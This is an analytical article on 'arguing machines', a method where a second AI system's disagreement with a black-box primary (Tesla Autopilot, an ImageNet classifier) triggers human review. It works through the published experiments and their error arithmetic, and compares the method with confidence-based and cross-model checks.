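# Arguing Machines: Using a Second AI System to Check Black-Box Decisions in Life-Critical Settings

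## What arguing machines are, and the argument for them

Arguing machines is a method for supervising an AI system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A second AI system, trained separately, does the same task alongside the first, and when their outputs differ by more than a set amount, a human makes the decision. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method on cars that steer themselves and proposed it for AI systems whose mistakes can kill people.

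The video *Arguing Machines* shows a simple version of the idea on the road. A Tesla travels along a highway under Autopilot, the manufacturer's driver-assistance software, which uses a single camera to track the road and steers the car. A small computer on the dashboard, with its own camera, runs a neural network that turns a sequence of road images into a steering command. This command goes only to a display, which draws a cyan line for Autopilot's steering and a pink line for the network's. Where lane markings have worn away, or in a construction zone, the lines may diverge, with one bending left while the other stays straight. The words "disagreement detected" then appear in red, which deepens as the gap widens, giving the driver a reason to take over. The narrator says that Autopilot is by far the better of the two systems. The weaker network is used only to check it, and a gap between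 the lines is taken as a sign that the road ahead is hard to read.

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019), the paper that goes with the video, names each part. The primary system is the AI whose decisions need checking, here Autopilot. The secondary system is the network, which learned the same task without any interaction with the primary. The arbitrator measures how far the two outputs differ and, if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, passes the case to the supervisor, the human who decides it, here the driver. Lowering the threshold lets fewer errors through unseen but gives the supervisor more work.

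A decision is life-critical if getting it wrong can kill someone. Fridman and colleagues narrow this to single decisions likely to hurt someone directly, rather than through a long chain of later events. Besides driving, they list medicine, nuclear engineering, aviation and autonomous weapons.

A black box is a system whose outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin writes that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Fridman and colleagues have both kinds in mind, citing the difficulty of building AI systems that can explain themselves and the reluctance of companies to reveal their products' uncertainty and errors.

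Rudin recommends replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand. This is the main alternative to everything discussed here, and it may well be better for an organisation designing a system from scratch. It is less useful to a driver or a hospital that has already bought a black-box product. Arguing machines can work with such a product because it needs only the product's outputs. It also avoids one of Rudin's criticisms, that an "explanation" in this field is usually a separate model built to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. The secondary system performs the task itself, and its output does not explain the primary system's decisions.

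### Where the framework came from

Arguing machines began as a way to find useful training data. A steering network learns little from another hour of straight highway. It needs examples of rare, awkward situations, called edge cases, but picking these out of months of video by hand is impractical. In a 2017 preprint, Lex Fridman, Benedikt Jenik and Bryan Reimer proposed using two steering systems to find them, since a scene where the systems disagree is probably worth examining.

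The 2018 version, with Li Ding as a fourth author, generalized this into a framework for black boxes that make life-critical decisions, and added image classification as a second test beside Autopilot. It appeared in June 2019 at a workshop of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Fridman and colleagues still describe two uses, finding edge cases offline and returning control to the human while the car is moving. False alarms matter much more in the second use, because a driver who gets a hundred of them will stop looking at the screen, while an engineer sorting recorded video can discard that many in a morning.

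Checking one AI with another is now common. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that examine nearly every code change at the company. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that UK business leaders use one AI to fact-check another.

### Averaging, disagreeing and giving reasons

People use two or more models together in several ways, and the word "arguing" makes them easy to confuse.

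The oldest approach is the ensemble, in which several models do the same task and a rule combines their outputs into one, by averaging or by vote. Ensembles are usually a little more accurate than their members, since one model's errors partly cancel another's. But merging the outputs discards the disagreement between them. Suppose one steering system puts out four degrees left and another four degrees right. The average is straight ahead, which neither system produced, and a driver could not tell from that output that anything was wrong.

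The original form of arguing machines uses the disagreement between the two systems but does not merge their outputs. The arbitrator compares the outputs only to decide whether to call the supervisor. Fridman and colleagues say explicitly that the "argument" is just the difference between the two steering angles. Neither system produces reasons, receives the other's output, or revises its own in response.

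A second system can catch errors that a model's own confidence score misses, as Gorbett and Jana (2026) argue for language models in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. A model's uncertainty is a fair guide when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, but it can't reveal confident errors, because a confident model reports low uncertainty whether its answer is right or wrong. In their example, a model answers with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model from another family, given the question and that answer, assigns the token "1942" a low probability.

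Gorbett and Jana turn this into a score. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer once, and writes nothing. For each token of the answer (a word or piece of a word) it yields a probability, given everything before it. If the answer has *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the score, which they call cross-model perplexity, is

exp( −(1/*T*) × (log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T) ).

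Cross-model perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model assigns to the tokens in the first model's answer. An answer whose tokens have a typical probability of one half scores 2, and one whose tokens have a typical probability of one in fifty scores 50. A related score, cross-model entropy, measures the second model's general uncertainty by how widely it spreads its probabilities at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose. The arbitrator compares either score with a threshold, much as it does with steering angles. The second model assesses an answer without first producing its own, so the check takes little compute.

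With only a number, the supervisor still has to work out what is wrong. In the argued version, the secondary system acts as a critic that reads the primary's answer, agrees or disagrees, and gives its reasons. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studies reviewers that work roughly this way. Each reads code or a document that another model wrote and lists supposed defects, with the location, description and severity of each. A person can look up the line in question and check whether the complaint holds. This makes the critic more useful than a red light on a screen, but it also adds a danger, because a description can be fluent and specific but false.

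### The case for the check, in five premises

Fridman and colleagues start from the view that errors are an inherent part of systems that learn from past examples, and very hard to engineer out completely. A designer can keep trying to make the system more accurate, or can add a human who catches what it gets wrong. A human who watches every decision saves no labour, so the check has to select the decisions worth watching. The argument that disagreement selects them well rests on these premises, the last of which only the argued version needs:

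1. If two systems give different answers, at least one of them is wrong.
2. When the primary system errs, the secondary usually gives a different answer.
3. Disputes are few enough, and the primary's errors common enough among them, to be worth a human's attention.
4. The supervisor decides disputed cases better than the primary system does.
5. Reasons for and against the primary's answer improve the supervisor's decision.

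The first premise is close to a logical truth when a question has a single right answer, but some questions have more than one. Two slightly different steering angles can both keep a car in its lane, and two labels can both fit a photograph of a dog in a car. A disagreement threshold above zero handles the steering case by ignoring small differences, but it also ignores those that matter. Even when the premise holds exactly, it doesn't establish which system is wrong. When the secondary system is as inferior as the one in the Tesla, the natural guess in any given disagreement is that the secondary is wrong.

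The method depends on premise 2, which is an empirical claim. If both systems make the same mistake, the arbitrator registers agreement and no one is alerted. This is an undetected shared error. Training the systems separately is supposed to make such errors rare, but they can be trained separately and still share influences. The network in the Tesla was trained on 420 hours of driving in which Autopilot was steering, so the training data reflected whatever habits Autopilot had. Song likewise warns that choosing a model from a different developer guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors.

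The premise does not require the secondary to be right, though. If the primary labels a lorry a bridge and the secondary labels it a cloud, their disagreement still alerts the supervisor. A secondary that picked among a thousand labels at random would almost never share the primary's mistakes, but it would also disagree with nearly every correct answer, so the supervisor would have to review almost every decision. A copy of the primary would never waste the supervisor's time, but only because it would never disagree. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore in tension. A useful secondary has to be accurate enough to agree with the primary on easy cases, but different enough to disagree when the primary is wrong.

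A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *d* be the disagreement rate, the share of all cases that go to the supervisor. Let *s* be the rate of undetected shared errors. Among disputed cases, let *p* be the share that the primary gets wrong and *h* the share that the supervisor gets wrong. Then

error rate of the primary alone = *s* + *d* × *p*

error rate with the check = *s* + *d* × *h*

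The check helps exactly when *h* is smaller than *p*, which is premise 4. How much it can help depends on *d* × *p*, the errors that disagreement exposes. The term *s* is the same in both lines, so a more skilled supervisor would not reduce it.

In an invented example, a good primary system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a weaker secondary system is wrong once in 100, and their errors are fully independent. In a million decisions, the primary makes 1,000 mistakes. The two systems disagree about 11,000 times, and the primary is right in about 10,000 of those cases, so a supervisor who always sided with it would be correct about 91% of the time. A supervisor who judges disagreements correctly 95% of the time reduces the errors from 1,000 to roughly 550, but one who is correct 85% of the time raises them to about 1,650. The check can therefore do harm even when the errors are fully independent,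 which is the most favourable case. To reduce errors, the supervisor must be right more than about 91% of the time, and that threshold rises as the primary system gets more accurate.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by formal proof. Under its assumptions, a human paired with a single AI system can outperform both members only if the pair settles disagreements in favour of whichever is correct. The same requirement applies to arguing machines, although their human supervisor chooses between two machine outputs or rejects both. Calling in a human therefore doesn't by itself improve decisions.

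In the abstract on the conference's proceedings page, Fridman and colleagues write that disagreement is sufficient to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy, given human supervision. The abstract in the paper itself has only "improve". The two lines of arithmetic show that the weaker wording is correct, because accuracy could rise without limit only if *s* and *h* could both shrink towards zero. With steering angles, lowering the threshold reduces *s*, but at the extreme every moment of driving counts as a dispute and the human is steering the car. With labels there is no threshold to lower, because two identical wrong labels don't differ. And *h* is zero only if the supervisor never errs.

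The fifth premise affects the arithmetic only through *h*, because reasons that arrive after a dispute has begun cannot expose an error both systems share or change the number of disputes. A good reason might lower *h* by drawing a doctor's attention to a shadow on the scan that the primary system missed, in cases where a bare warning would have left the doctor guessing. A bad but persuasive reason might raise *h* by leading the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

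## Disagreement as a sign of error: the image-classification experiment

Fridman and colleagues tested the method on photographs with known correct labels, which make errors easy to count. They used the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, which the networks did not see in training. ImageNet was for years the standard test of image recognition, and it requires a classifier to pick one of 1,000 labels for each picture.

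The primary system is ResNet-50, a fifty-layer neural network treated as a black box that outputs only its answer. The secondary system is VGG-16, an older sixteen-layer network with a somewhat higher error rate. Both networks classify each image from its centre, and a dispute is any case where their top answers differ. No human took part. Instead, Fridman and colleagues calculated what the error rate would be if a person labelled every disputed image correctly.

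The networks disagreed on 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the set.

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| The two networks averaged | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Human labels equally many random images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Human labels the disputed images | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its five best guesses. The abstract gives the top-5 figures, but the top-1 figures are easier to analyse because the arbitrator also compares first choices.

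Averaging the networks barely helps. The fairest comparison is with having the human label randomly chosen images, since the amount of work is the same. A perfect human who labels a random 23.3% of the images removes 23.3% of the errors, which lowers top-1 error from 25.2% to 19.3%. Arguing machines cut top-1 error by 14.5 points, and about 5.9 of those come from having a perfect human label that many images. The other 8.6 come from choosing the images by disagreement, which finds errors much better than choosing at random.

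ResNet was wrong in 62.4% of disputes (precision), compared with 25.2% of images picked at random. The disputes included 57.6% of ResNet's errors (recall). For top-5 answers, recall was 64.6% but precision was only 22.2%, because two networks can differ in their first choice while both have the right label among their top five. Under top-5 scoring, the human would therefore have been checking an answer that already counted as right in nearly four out of five disputes.

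VGG-16 dates from 2014 and ResNet-50 from 2015, so their scores are outdated. The experiment is still worth examining closely because the published percentages are enough to reconstruct what happened across all 50,000 images.

### Where the errors went

The two networks can agree on the right label or on a wrong one. When they disagree, ResNet may be right, VGG may be right, or neither. Fridman and colleagues give no counts for these outcomes, but their figures fix them to within rounding:

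1. ResNet is wrong on 25.2% of 50,000 images, about 12,600, and VGG on 29.0%, about 14,500.
2. ResNet is wrong in 62.4% of the 11,645 disputes, about 7,260, and right in the other 4,385.
3. The rest of ResNet's errors, 12,600 − 7,260 = 5,340, fall where the networks agree. These are the undetected shared errors. They make up 10.7% of all images, which matches the published error rate with the check.
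4. VGG makes the same 5,340 errors, so it is wrong in 14,500 − 5,340 = 9,160 disputes and right in the other 2,485.
5. That leaves 11,645 − 4,385 − 2,485 = 4,775 disputes in which both are wrong.

| Outcome | Images | Share of all images | Does the human see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33,015 | 66.0% | No |
| Both wrong, same label | 5,340 | 10.7% | No |
| ResNet right, VGG wrong | 4,385 | 8.8% | Yes |
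| ResNet wrong, VGG right | 2,485 | 5.0% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different labels | 4,775 | 9.6% | Yes |

Fridman and colleagues call it surprising that two similar networks with the same training data "do not fail the same way". The table only partly supports this. VGG also misclassifies 10,115 of the 12,600 images that ResNet gets wrong, or 80%. If their errors were independent, they would have overlapped on only about 3,650 images.

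The method works largely because two wrong networks often pick different wrong labels, which is easy with 1,000 to choose from. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, two wrong answers are always the same. If these networks' failures overlapped as much on such a question, disagreement would expose only 2,485 of the 12,600 errors, and recall would drop from 57.6% to about 20%.

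Most of the gain also depends on the hypothetical human supplying labels that neither network offered. The human has to do this for 4,775 of the 7,260 errors the check removes, or about two-thirds. VGG had the right answer for the other 2,485. If the human could only choose between the two networks' answers, and always chose the right one when it was there, top-1 error would fall to 20.2%, which is slightly worse than letting a perfect human label random images.

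### An imperfect supervisor

With the measured values put in, the earlier formula (undetected shared errors, plus the disagreement rate times the supervisor's error on disputes) becomes

remaining error = 10.7% + 23.3% × *h*

With a supervisor who never errs, the error rate is the published 10.7%. If the supervisor gets 10% of disputes wrong, the rate rises to 10.7% + 2.3% = 13.0%. At 62.4% wrong, it reaches 10.7% + 14.5% = 25.2%, which is ResNet's own error rate, so there is no gain. This break-even point equals the precision figure.

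Someone who tossed a coin between the two answers would fall short of the required 38% accuracy and raise the error to 27.1%. The requirement is this low, compared with 91% in the earlier invented example, only because ResNet does so badly on disputed images.

Disputed cases may also be harder than average for people. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) reports that the average error of a panel of AI forecasters rose from 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement to 21.1 in the quarter with the most. The error of a trivial forecast, that prices would not change, rose by about the same amount, from 9.9 to 21.2. Disagreement there tracked the difficulty of the case, and a case that is hard for machines may well be hard for the supervisor too. Only experiments with people can show how often real supervisors err.

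ImageNet's labels are also sometimes wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. One photograph was originally labelled only "computer mouse", and the new annotation adds a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone, among other things. If one network answered "desk" and the other "keyboard", they would disagree even though both were right, and both answers would count as errors under the original label.

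Wrong labels are more common among the images that a network appears to misclassify. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a wrong label on 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies, against 11.1% of all images. At that rate, about 3,500 of the 12,600 errors in the table involve a wrong label. Some of the 5,340 shared errors are probably images on which both networks were right, which would make the check better than it looks. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses unanimous agreement on an answer that differs from the label to find suspect labels. On the other hand, the experiment's "always correct" human always reproduces the given labels, including the wrong ones, so a person who named what was really in the picture would score worse.

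Careful people also make mistakes on these images. Volkov and colleagues trained their annotators in-house. On a set of hard images where these annotators disagreed with the AI model GPT-4o, they accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

### Can disagreement "arbitrarily improve" accuracy?

The abstract of the 2018 preprint of *Arguing Machines* also contains the "arbitrarily improve" claim, which the earlier arithmetic showed to be too strong. With the pair of networks in this experiment, even a perfect supervisor could not bring top-1 error below 10.7%, because the supervisor reviews only disputes and never sees the 5,340 errors the networks share.

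To reduce the error further, someone also has to review agreed images. About one agreed answer in seven is wrong (5,340 of 38,355), so reviewing a hundred agreed images finds about 14 errors, compared with 62 for a hundred disputed ones. Reviewing all the agreed images as well would bring the error to zero, but a human would then be labelling the entire set without any help from the networks.

The lowest achievable rate of undetected errors depends on which systems are compared. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the same 50,000 images and found only 1,892 (3.8%) that all of them got wrong. A rule that called the human unless all 66 agreed would therefore leave errors undetected on at most 3.8% of images, and most of those images are mislabeled in the answer key. It would also call the human far more often, since one differing answer would be enough. Using more accurate systems would not necessarily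 lower the rate, because their errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this tendency among language models.

Fridman and colleagues could measure how often both systems agreed on a wrong answer because ImageNet comes with labels. In actual use, such as in a hospital, there are no labels for the cases on which the two systems agree. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about the systems, only judgments of items outside the flagged pool can establish how much the pool misses. For arguing machines, this means having people review a random sample of agreed cases.

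At ImageNet's error rates, a sample of 1,000 would be plenty because it would contain about 139 errors, give or take 21. Estimating how often rare errors occur takes a far larger sample. To be 95% sure that the systems share an error in fewer than one in 100,000 of the cases where they agree, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 such cases and find no shared errors.

### Disagreement or confidence?

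If the first network can flag its own doubtful answers, a second may not be worth the extra computation. ResNet-50 gives every label a score between zero and one, and the highest score is a rough measure of its confidence. In selective prediction, which dates from the 1950s, a system answers only when its confidence is above a set level and leaves the other cases to a human.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) has ResNet-50 classify only the ImageNet images on which its confidence is above a threshold. The algorithm uses a labelled sample to find a threshold that keeps the error rate on those images below a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. At one setting, the network answers 76.8% of the images and gets 14.75% of those wrong. If a perfect human labelled the rest, 11.3% of all images would still be wrong. Using disagreement between two networks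 to choose which images the human labels left 10.7% wrong, with almost exactly the same amount of human work.

Even this small gap is probably due more to the networks than to the method. Extrapolation from the published settings suggests that Geifman and El-Yaniv's version of ResNet-50 was wrong on about 26% of images, compared with 25.2% in the arguing-machines experiment. If so, confidence would have caught roughly 57% of its errors, compared with 57.6% for disagreement. On top-5 error, the measure in the abstract, confidence does better. It leaves an error of 2.9% when a human labels 18% of the images, while disagreement leaves 2.8% when a human labels 23%.

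Confidence also lets an operator choose how many images a human reviews, which comparing two labels does not. Geifman and El-Yaniv's figures imply a top-1 error of 6.4% when the human labels 35% of the images, 2.3% at 51%, and 0.4% at 74%. If either signal can reduce error "arbitrarily", it is confidence, for an operator willing to pay for that much human labour.

Both are far from ideal. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure such systems against a perfect ordering, which would send every wrong answer to the human before any right one. ResNet was wrong on 25.2% of images and a human labelled 23.3%, so a perfect ordering would have left an error of 1.9%. The usual correction for overconfidence rescales the scores so that "80% sure" means right 80% of the time. They find that this barely helps, because it leaves the images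 in nearly the same order. Ensembles of five separately trained networks helped most, since combining their scores changes the order. This counts in favour of extra systems, although the benefit came from merging their scores, not from comparing their answers.

On ImageNet, then, VGG-16 gave the supervisor little beyond what ResNet's own scores could have provided. The case for a second system therefore depends on situations where those scores are missing or misleading. A black-box product such as Autopilot outputs a steering angle but no measure of uncertainty. Where scores are available, they can mislead when the input differs from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence under such shifts, for instance on cancer images from a hospital outside the training set. A secondary system trained on the same data might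 fail there too.

Language models can also be confidently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1 family models each question 50 times and used the consistency of the answers as a measure of confidence. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

Disagreement between two models can identify errors better than repeated answers from one model. Gorbett and Jana tested this disagreement, the original arguing-machines signal, alongside their own measures. They rated each signal by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Disagreement scored 0.76 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.90 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.61 and 0.73 for a measure based on ten repeated answers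 from the first model. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the repeated-answer measure scored slightly higher.

In that comparison, however, the second model was always over five percentage points more accurate than the first. When the checker is that much better, a disagreement often means that the checker is right, and the operator might do better to use it as the main model. When two models were almost equally accurate on a trivia test, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Both of Fridman and colleagues' experiments used a checker weaker than the model it checked, an arrangement that Gorbett and Jana did not test.

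Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, come closer to a check between equals, using five models of similar size from different developers on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so that both signals used ten answers in total. Their combined score is the average difference between a model's answers and those of the other models, which equals the model's inconsistency with itself plus its extra distance from the others. On every task, this score on average separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-consistency did.

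Much of the advantage came from detecting confident errors. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. The score worked best on questions with a single right answer; on tasks such as summarising, good answers also differ from each other.

However, the second system has to be substantially different from the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a small language model stored at different numerical precisions. The copies' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the model's own uncertainty, so it added very little information beyond that uncertainty.

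Disagreement may still be useful for estimating how many errors a system makes when there is no answer key. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that when two networks of the same design learn from different samples of data, the rate at which they disagree on new images nearly equals the error rate of each. The two rates are also close for the ImageNet pair, which disagreed on 23.3% of images, while ResNet's error rate was 25.2%. Disagreement missed 5,340 of ResNet's errors, but the count happened to be mostly offset by 4,385 disputes in which ResNet was right. A disagreement rate can therefore be a good estimate of how many answers are wrong even when disagreement is a much poorer guide to which answers are wrong.

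The estimate isn't always reliable either. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, note that the theory behind the near-equality requires the networks' combined confidence to match their accuracy. They found that this match can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an operator most needs the estimate. Checking whether the match still holds on new data requires labels for that data.

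## Thresholds and false alarms: the Tesla Autopilot experiment

Unlike ImageNet, which labels each image with the correct answer, driving data has no correct steering angle to check against. In the driving half of *Arguing Machines*, Fridman and colleagues therefore used disengagements as a sign that the primary system was in difficulty. A disengagement is the moment when control returns to the driver, either because the driver takes over or because Autopilot switches itself off. If the two systems tend to disagree just before disengagements, a disagreement could warn a driver of trouble.

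The recordings cover 420 hours of driving under Autopilot's control in 16 Teslas with the first generation of the software. They contain 45 million video frames and 6,500 disengagements, about one every four minutes.

The secondary system is a convolutional network, a common design for processing images. Five convolutional layers pick out visual patterns, and four more layers reduce them to one number, the steering angle. The input is three difference images covering the last second. Fridman and colleagues made each one by subtracting video frames a third of a second apart, which removes whatever stays still in the picture and leaves what moves, such as lane markings. Of the five input formats they tried, this one gave the smallest steering error and a single colour frame gave the largest.

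Most driving is nearly straight, so a network trained on all of it could do well by hardly steering. To prevent this, Fridman and colleagues balanced the number of frames across one-degree ranges of steering angle, from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. That left about 100,000 frames for training, equivalent to less than one of the 420 hours of driving. The network was trained to predict the angle at which Autopilot had steered.

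### From two angles to an alarm

The arbitrator looks at one second of driving at a time, or 30 frames:

1. It limits each system's angle to between −10 and 10 degrees and divides it by 10, which gives a number from −1 to 1.
2. It takes the gap between the two numbers in each frame and adds up the 30 gaps.
3. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, which Fridman and colleagues set at 10.

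If *a* and *b* are the two limited angles in degrees, the total is

*D* = ( |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*₃₀ − *b*₃₀| ) / 10.

The bars mean that a gap counts the same in either direction. Fridman and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but without the bars, half a second of veering left would cancel half a second of veering right.

A total of 10 over 30 frames averages one-third per frame, or about 3.3 degrees, so the alarm goes off when the average difference between the two systems over one second exceeds that. A steady gap of three degrees never triggers it, while a gap of ten degrees does so in about a third of a second. Because angles are capped at 10 degrees, the arbitrator cannot detect a difference between two larger angles in the same direction. On a sharp bend, commands of 12 and 25 degrees both become 1 and count as perfect agreement.

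Fridman and colleagues fitted a Tesla Model S with a webcam, a small Nvidia computer and a 23-inch screen over the centre console. The delay from camera to screen was under 200 milliseconds. They write that during a demonstration in evening rush hour, the system appeared to work reliably and helped to warn the driver of difficult situations several times. They give no count of correct or false alarms, so the drive shows that the check can run in real time but not how accurate its warnings are. In the *Arguing Machines* video, the narrator admits that deepening red text was a poor way to show the size of a disagreement. He also suggests that when the driver is steering, disagreement from the network could be a sign that the driver is distracted.

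### What the 90.4% measures

According to the abstract of *Arguing Machines*, the method can predict 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging, but the experiment in the paper measures something else.

Fridman and colleagues define a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it. They sampled windows evenly from these periods and from the rest of the driving, then calculated the false accept rate, which is the share of ordinary windows that set off the alarm, and the false reject rate, which is the share of disengagement windows that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. The mean of the two rates was lowest at a threshold of 10, where it was 9.6%, equivalent to an accuracy of 90.4%.

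The figure is therefore an average of the accuracy on disengagement windows and the accuracy on ordinary windows, weighted equally. It equals the share of disengagement windows detected only if the two error rates are the same, and the paper doesn't report them separately. Fridman and colleagues also treat all 6,500 disengagements as situations that a human handled better, without using anyone's labels.

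The driver has control by the last second of each disengagement period. The car reports the position of its steering wheel regardless of who is turning it, so a steering difference in that second is probably between the network and the driver. Drivers can also start turning the wheel while the software is still on. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers takeovers from driver-assistance systems in many makes of car. In 65.6% of the takeovers made by braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged.

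Neither effect can account for much of the result. The median head start in Wang and Zhou's data was only 0.08 seconds. If the two error rates were equal, an alarm that caught every window in the final second would still have to catch about 88% of the earlier ones. The figure doesn't show how early the alarm comes, because it combines windows five seconds before a disengagement with windows immediately before it. This matters because the value of a warning depends on how long the driver needs to take over.

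### Alarms in ordinary driving

Equal weighting is a reasonable way to compare thresholds, but disengagement periods make up much less than half of actual driving. The published totals give an estimate of the base rate, which is how common an event is in ordinary operation. At six seconds each, 6,500 disengagement periods last 39,000 seconds, or 10.8 hours, which is about 2.6% of the 420 hours of driving.

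To estimate how often the alarm would be right, assume that all 6,500 disengagements fall within the 420 hours, that their periods don't overlap, and that the sampled windows are typical of the rest. Assume also that both error rates are 9.6%. Then:

genuine alarms = 39,000 seconds × 90.4% ≈ 35,300 seconds

false alarms = 1,473,000 seconds × 9.6% ≈ 141,400 seconds

Only about a fifth of the alarm time is genuine. False alarms take up 337 seconds of each hour, or more than five and a half minutes. If each false alarm lasted five seconds, the driver would get about 67 an hour.

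Fridman and colleagues write that, for any second of Autopilot driving in their test data, the method predicts with 90.4% accuracy whether a disengagement will follow within five seconds. On these assumptions, an alarm that never went off would be 97.4% accurate but useless, so accuracy is a poor measure for rare events.

The assumption of equal error rates matters a good deal. The table keeps their mean at 9.6% and varies the balance between them.

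| False accept rate | False reject rate | Alarm seconds that are genuine | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.2% | 52% | 1.2 minutes |
| 5% | 14.2% | 31% | 2.9 minutes |
| 9.6% | 9.6% | 20% | 5.6 minutes |
| 15% | 4.2% | 14% | 8.8 minutes |

Even in the top row, almost half of the alarm time is false. Wang and Zhou point out that measuring false alarms per hour requires continuous driving records. Fridman and colleagues had 420 hours of such records and could have counted the alarms directly, but they published only the evenly sampled result.

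Disagreement is informative despite its poor precision. In the ImageNet experiment, errors were about 2.5 times as common among disputed images as among all images (62.4% against 25.2%). On the road, under equal error rates, disengagement periods are nearly eight times as common among alarm seconds as among all seconds (20% against 2.6%). Disagreement is therefore more informative in the driving data, but its precision is lower because disengagements are much rarer than ImageNet errors. This rarity is a problem for premise 3, which holds that the primary system's errors are common enough among disputes to deserve a human's attention. As the primary system improves, its errors become rarer, and the same false accept rate produces more false alarms for each genuine one.

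Choosing a threshold also means judging how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Ordinary seconds outnumber disengagement seconds by about 38 to 1, so giving the two error rates equal weight treats one missed second as about 38 times as bad as one second of false alarm. That ratio could be far too low if the miss causes a crash, or too high if false alarms lead the driver to ignore the screen. Setting a threshold for use in cars would require evidence about the harm from both kinds of error, which the experiment does not provide.

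### Disengagements are not errors

The calculation so far counts an alarm as genuine whenever the driver then disengages Autopilot. But drivers also disengage Autopilot when it has made no mistake, for example to leave the motorway at their exit.

Such cases are common. Of the 16,446 takeovers in Wang and Zhou's full collection, 9,863 (60%) were for turns, lane changes, or stops at traffic lights and signs. The share is probably lower for first-generation Autopilot, which people used mainly on highways, but the 6,500 disengagements were not similarly filtered.

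Drivers also take over for personal reasons. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about Autopilot and a newer Tesla system that also drives on city streets. Some took over because they enjoyed driving or were in a hurry, and others because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users. The researchers recruited participants through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men, so the interviews are better evidence that these reasons exist than of how common they are.

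Disengagements by professional test drivers are no more reliable a guide. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), a US Department of Transportation study, examined reports from companies testing automated cars in 2022 and 2023. Humans initiated 86% of the disengagements on average, some of them purely out of caution. Only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what had happened, so an analyst could seldom tell whether a driver had responded to a near miss or was just nervous.

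*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a later study by the MIT group, labelled a larger set of Autopilot disengagements. It reports 8,729 "tricky situations" among 18,928 disengagements, or about 46%. *Arguing Machines* also uses the word "tricky" in its introduction, so the claim in its abstract may refer to similar annotation. If the same share of the 6,500 disengagements were challenging, and the alarm caught challenging and routine disengagements equally well, only about one in eleven seconds of alarm would occur in a challenging situation.

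The annotators also judged that the driver had responded in time in all 8,729 of those situations. An alarm is most valuable when the driver has failed to notice a problem, but a driver who disengages Autopilot has usually noticed one. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the alarm matches the judgment of attentive drivers, and it provides little evidence on whether the alarm would catch problems that inattentive drivers miss.

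The stand-in can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose Autopilot drifts towards the edge of its lane for two seconds and then recovers without the driver taking over. An alarm during the drift would be useful, but the evaluation counts it as false. The true share of worthwhile alarms could therefore be higher than calculated, and someone would have to watch the recordings to find out by how much.

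### When both steering choices are safe

Premise 1, that at least one of two different answers must be wrong, is much weaker for steering than for labelling photographs. The threshold filters out small differences in steering style, but larger differences can also be harmless. A car can pass a pothole on the left or the right. At a fork, two systems can steer towards different branches, and the choice depends on where the driver wants to go.

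One driver interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter described this sort of disagreement with the car. The driver often took over in corners because the car didn't drive as the driver would have, but admitted that it would probably have got through them safely.

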